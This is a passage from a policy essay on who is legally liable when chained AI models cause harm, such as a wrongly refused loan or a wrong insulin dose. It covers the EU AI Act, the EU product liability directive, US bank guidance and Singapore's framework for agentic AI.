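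Cobbe and colleagues criticised the draft Act because a customer could become responsible for the training and testing of a model it had no access to, while the company that built the model had no duties. The final Article 25 partly fixes this, but a supplier can still forbid high-risk uses in its standard terms, and a customer that ignores the ban loses its right to the supplier's help under this article.

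None of these high-risk duties applied in late 2026. An amendment in the Digital Omnibus package, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws. High-risk systems already in use by then are generally covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This leaves open whether a new parser in a chain counts as a significant change to the design of the whole system.

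### Systemic risk in the AI Act

Since August 2025, the Act has required makers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on their models documentation of what those models can and cannot do. The lender can therefore already expect this documentation from the language model's supplier, though it would not reveal the mismatch between the other two components.

Makers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess and reduce "systemic risk". Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, quote the Act's definition, which has three main parts:

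- The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.
- It must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society.
- It must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which means the companies that build on a model and their customers.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

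This definition differs from the usual one in finance, where systemic risk means that connected failures could bring down the whole financial system. If hundreds of lenders used the same language model and it wrongly refused the same kind of applicant everywhere, that might count as a systemic risk under the Act. The same refusals would not count if they came from a mismatch between a narrow parser and a narrow scoring model, however many people lost out, because neither is a general-purpose model. The Act's introductory notes mention interaction between systems and chain reactions, but as examples of risks from general-purpose models.

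### Who pays for the harm

Compensation comes mostly from other laws. The newest is the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which lets people claim without proving that anyone was careless. They have to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. Software counts as a product even if it runs on the supplier's servers, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer.

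The directive would not help the loan applicant, because it does not allow claims for purely financial loss or for discrimination by itself. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out the same gap for AI agents. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses their money.

The outcome changes if the same kind of mismatch injures someone. Suppose one model reports a patient's blood sugar in millimoles per litre, but the model that sets the insulin dose takes its input in milligrams per decilitre. The number for the same blood sugar level is 18 times larger in the second unit, so the patient gets the wrong dose and ends up in hospital.

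A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. According to Mondaq's *Neues Produkthaftungssystem*, an article on Germany's draft law, courts must also consider how the product will foreseeably interact with other products that people typically use with it. A component could therefore be defective even if it works as specified. Greenberg Traurig's *New German Product Liability Regime* (2026) adds that the component's maker may be liable if the maker agreed to the integration and the component caused the damage.

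A component's maker has a defence if the fault lies in the design of the larger product, so the company that assembled the insulin system is the most likely defendant. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them without knowing which deserves most of the blame, and the companies can argue among themselves about how to divide it.

The directive works less well for open networks. A manufacturer is responsible for a connected service only if the service is within its control, for example because the manufacturer supplies it or has agreed to the connection. Making a connection technically possible does not count as agreeing to it. The manufacturer of an agent that can contact any other agent would therefore not automatically be responsible for all those other agents, although its own agent might be defective if it accepted obviously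 dangerous data.

### Getting the evidence

An injured person usually lacks the information needed to show who is accountable. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that, under the directive, courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise.

Germany's law, published on 27 October 2026, goes further. It also lets courts order disclosure from suppliers and software providers that are not parties to the case, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). A patient who sues the company that assembled the insulin system could therefore get evidence from the makers of both models. But an outside supplier can refuse to reveal its trade secrets, and if it does not disclose evidence, the court does not presume on that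 basis that the product was defective.

The directive covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, but EU countries first have to write it into national law. Less than four months before that date, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had done so (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft laws. Germany has since done so too. On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not published a draft, although its government expected to meet the deadline. Where a country is late, an injured person generally cannot sue a company directly under the directive. In the UK, the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 to treat software and AI as products, but the government will not decide whether to legislate until after a final report expected in late 2027.

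### What the loan applicant can do

Other laws give the applicant a better chance. EU data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. The score's supplier is then responsible for that decision, even though the lender sends the refusal letter. The law also requires personal data to be accurate, and the applicant might claim compensation if the lender recorded a two-week payment as her monthly income.

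She could also sue for negligence, but would have to prove that a particular company was careless. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make this easier, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a Member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a new attempt. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the parliament's centrist groups disagree about whether to bring the rules back.

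### Binding rules and guidance in the US and Singapore

American bank regulators have addressed combinations of models more directly than the EU has, but only in guidance. On 17 April 2026, three agencies replaced the model risk guidance that banks had followed since 2011 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

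The new guidance recommends that banks assess the risk of their models together as well as one by one. The combined risk includes interactions between models, and weaknesses they share because they use the same data, assumptions or methods. The guidance also warns that a sound model can be very risky if a bank misuses it, as happened with the scoring model. It recommends that banks check models they buy from suppliers even if they cannot see the code.

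But the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, because they are new and changing fast, and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them. If the lender were a US bank, the guidance would cover its scoring model and perhaps its parser, but not the language model that refused the loan. The guidance is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

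The binding US rules place duties on particular companies. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give rejected applicants specific reasons or tell them how to get those reasons. An applicant who reads that her monthly income is €1,200 could then see the mistake at once. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, stops a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm on its own. This applies to every company in a chain, but each can still argue that its own component did not cause the harm.

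The US National Institute of Standards and Technology began an initiative on AI agents in 2026 that covers security, identity and how agents work together. The agency's standards are voluntary, but identity standards could still help courts, because a company that receives data from an unknown agent has nobody to hold responsible for that data.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, recommends setting limits on what an agent can do before putting it to use, keeping people accountable for it, adding technical controls and informing users. It also advises companies to agree on responsibilities with their suppliers. This would have been good advice for the lender, but the framework is voluntary too, so a court deciding who owes the applicant €1,500 would have to apply Singapore's ordinary law.

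### Risks that cross categories

The AI Act sorts systems into risk categories largely by what people use them for. Shur-Ofry argues in *A Networks-of-Networks Perspective on AI Policy* that this approach misses failures that spread from one network to another. In Italy in 2003, a power failure disrupted the internet. The disruption disabled an internet-based system that controlled the power grid, which made the power failure worse. Railways, hospitals and financial services then failed. Simulations suggest that connected networks can collapse after fewer initial failures than a single network can.

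A change to the loan example shows how her argument applies to AI. Suppose a payroll company uses a language model to lay out payslips, and after an update the model leaves out the pay period. Laying out payslips is not a high-risk use, so the payroll company has no duty under the Act to assess the effect on borrowers. But five lenders might misread the income of thousands of people. Each lender's system is high-risk, and each could manage its system's risks carefully without learning where the error came from.

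Shur-Ofry wants regulators to consider how connected a system is when they decide whether it is high-risk. She also wants faster ways to update the categories, and closer scrutiny of general-purpose models that many other systems rely on. The closer scrutiny seems the easiest to apply, because regulators can identify the largest providers.

Connectedness would be harder to use as a test. A spelling checker may be connected to thousands of systems and do very little damage in any of them, while one connection between a glucose reader and an insulin pump can kill. A company may also not know who uses its output, as when the marketing team in the earlier example found fraud scores in a log. Shur-Ofry's main cases come from power grids and other infrastructure, and she accepts that the research is too young for firm conclusions. Her argument therefore supports letting regulators ask about connections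 more strongly than it supports treating every well-connected system as dangerous.

### Why the law looks for a company

A network cannot pay compensation or appear in court, so someone with a legal identity has to. Holding one company responsible can also prevent more harm than dividing responsibility. Suppose the payslip mismatch costs 200 applicants a year €1,500 each, or €300,000 in total, and a check that would find it costs €100,000. If a court divided the compensation equally among the lender and its three suppliers, each would expect to pay €75,000, so none would have a financial reason to pay for the check alone. They could share the cost of the check, but the suppliers may not know of one another. If the lender had to pay the whole €300,000, it would save money by paying for the check.

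The lender also decided how to connect the models, and it is the only company the applicant has dealt with. If a supplier caused the problem, the lender can use its contracts to recover money from that supplier. The product liability directive relies on similar reasoning, since its introductory notes describe liability without fault as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly.

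Cobbe and colleagues give the best reason not to stop at the lender's liability. If the lender is a small firm that had to accept a large provider's contract, it may be unable to inspect the model or recover any money from the provider, and making the lender pay will not improve the model. They suggest focusing particularly on the few providers on which many others depend, and on which company actually controls each part of the work. The law could combine these approaches by having the applicant claim from the lender and giving the lender a right, which no standard contract could remove, to recover from its suppliers.

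That would still not solve the problem of the faulty payslips, because each of the five lenders would see at most a fifth of it. The same is true of pricing programs that keep prices high without their owners agreeing to it. Only an authority that collects reports from many companies could recognise the pattern, and it would need the power to question a payroll company even if the company's software had broken no rule.
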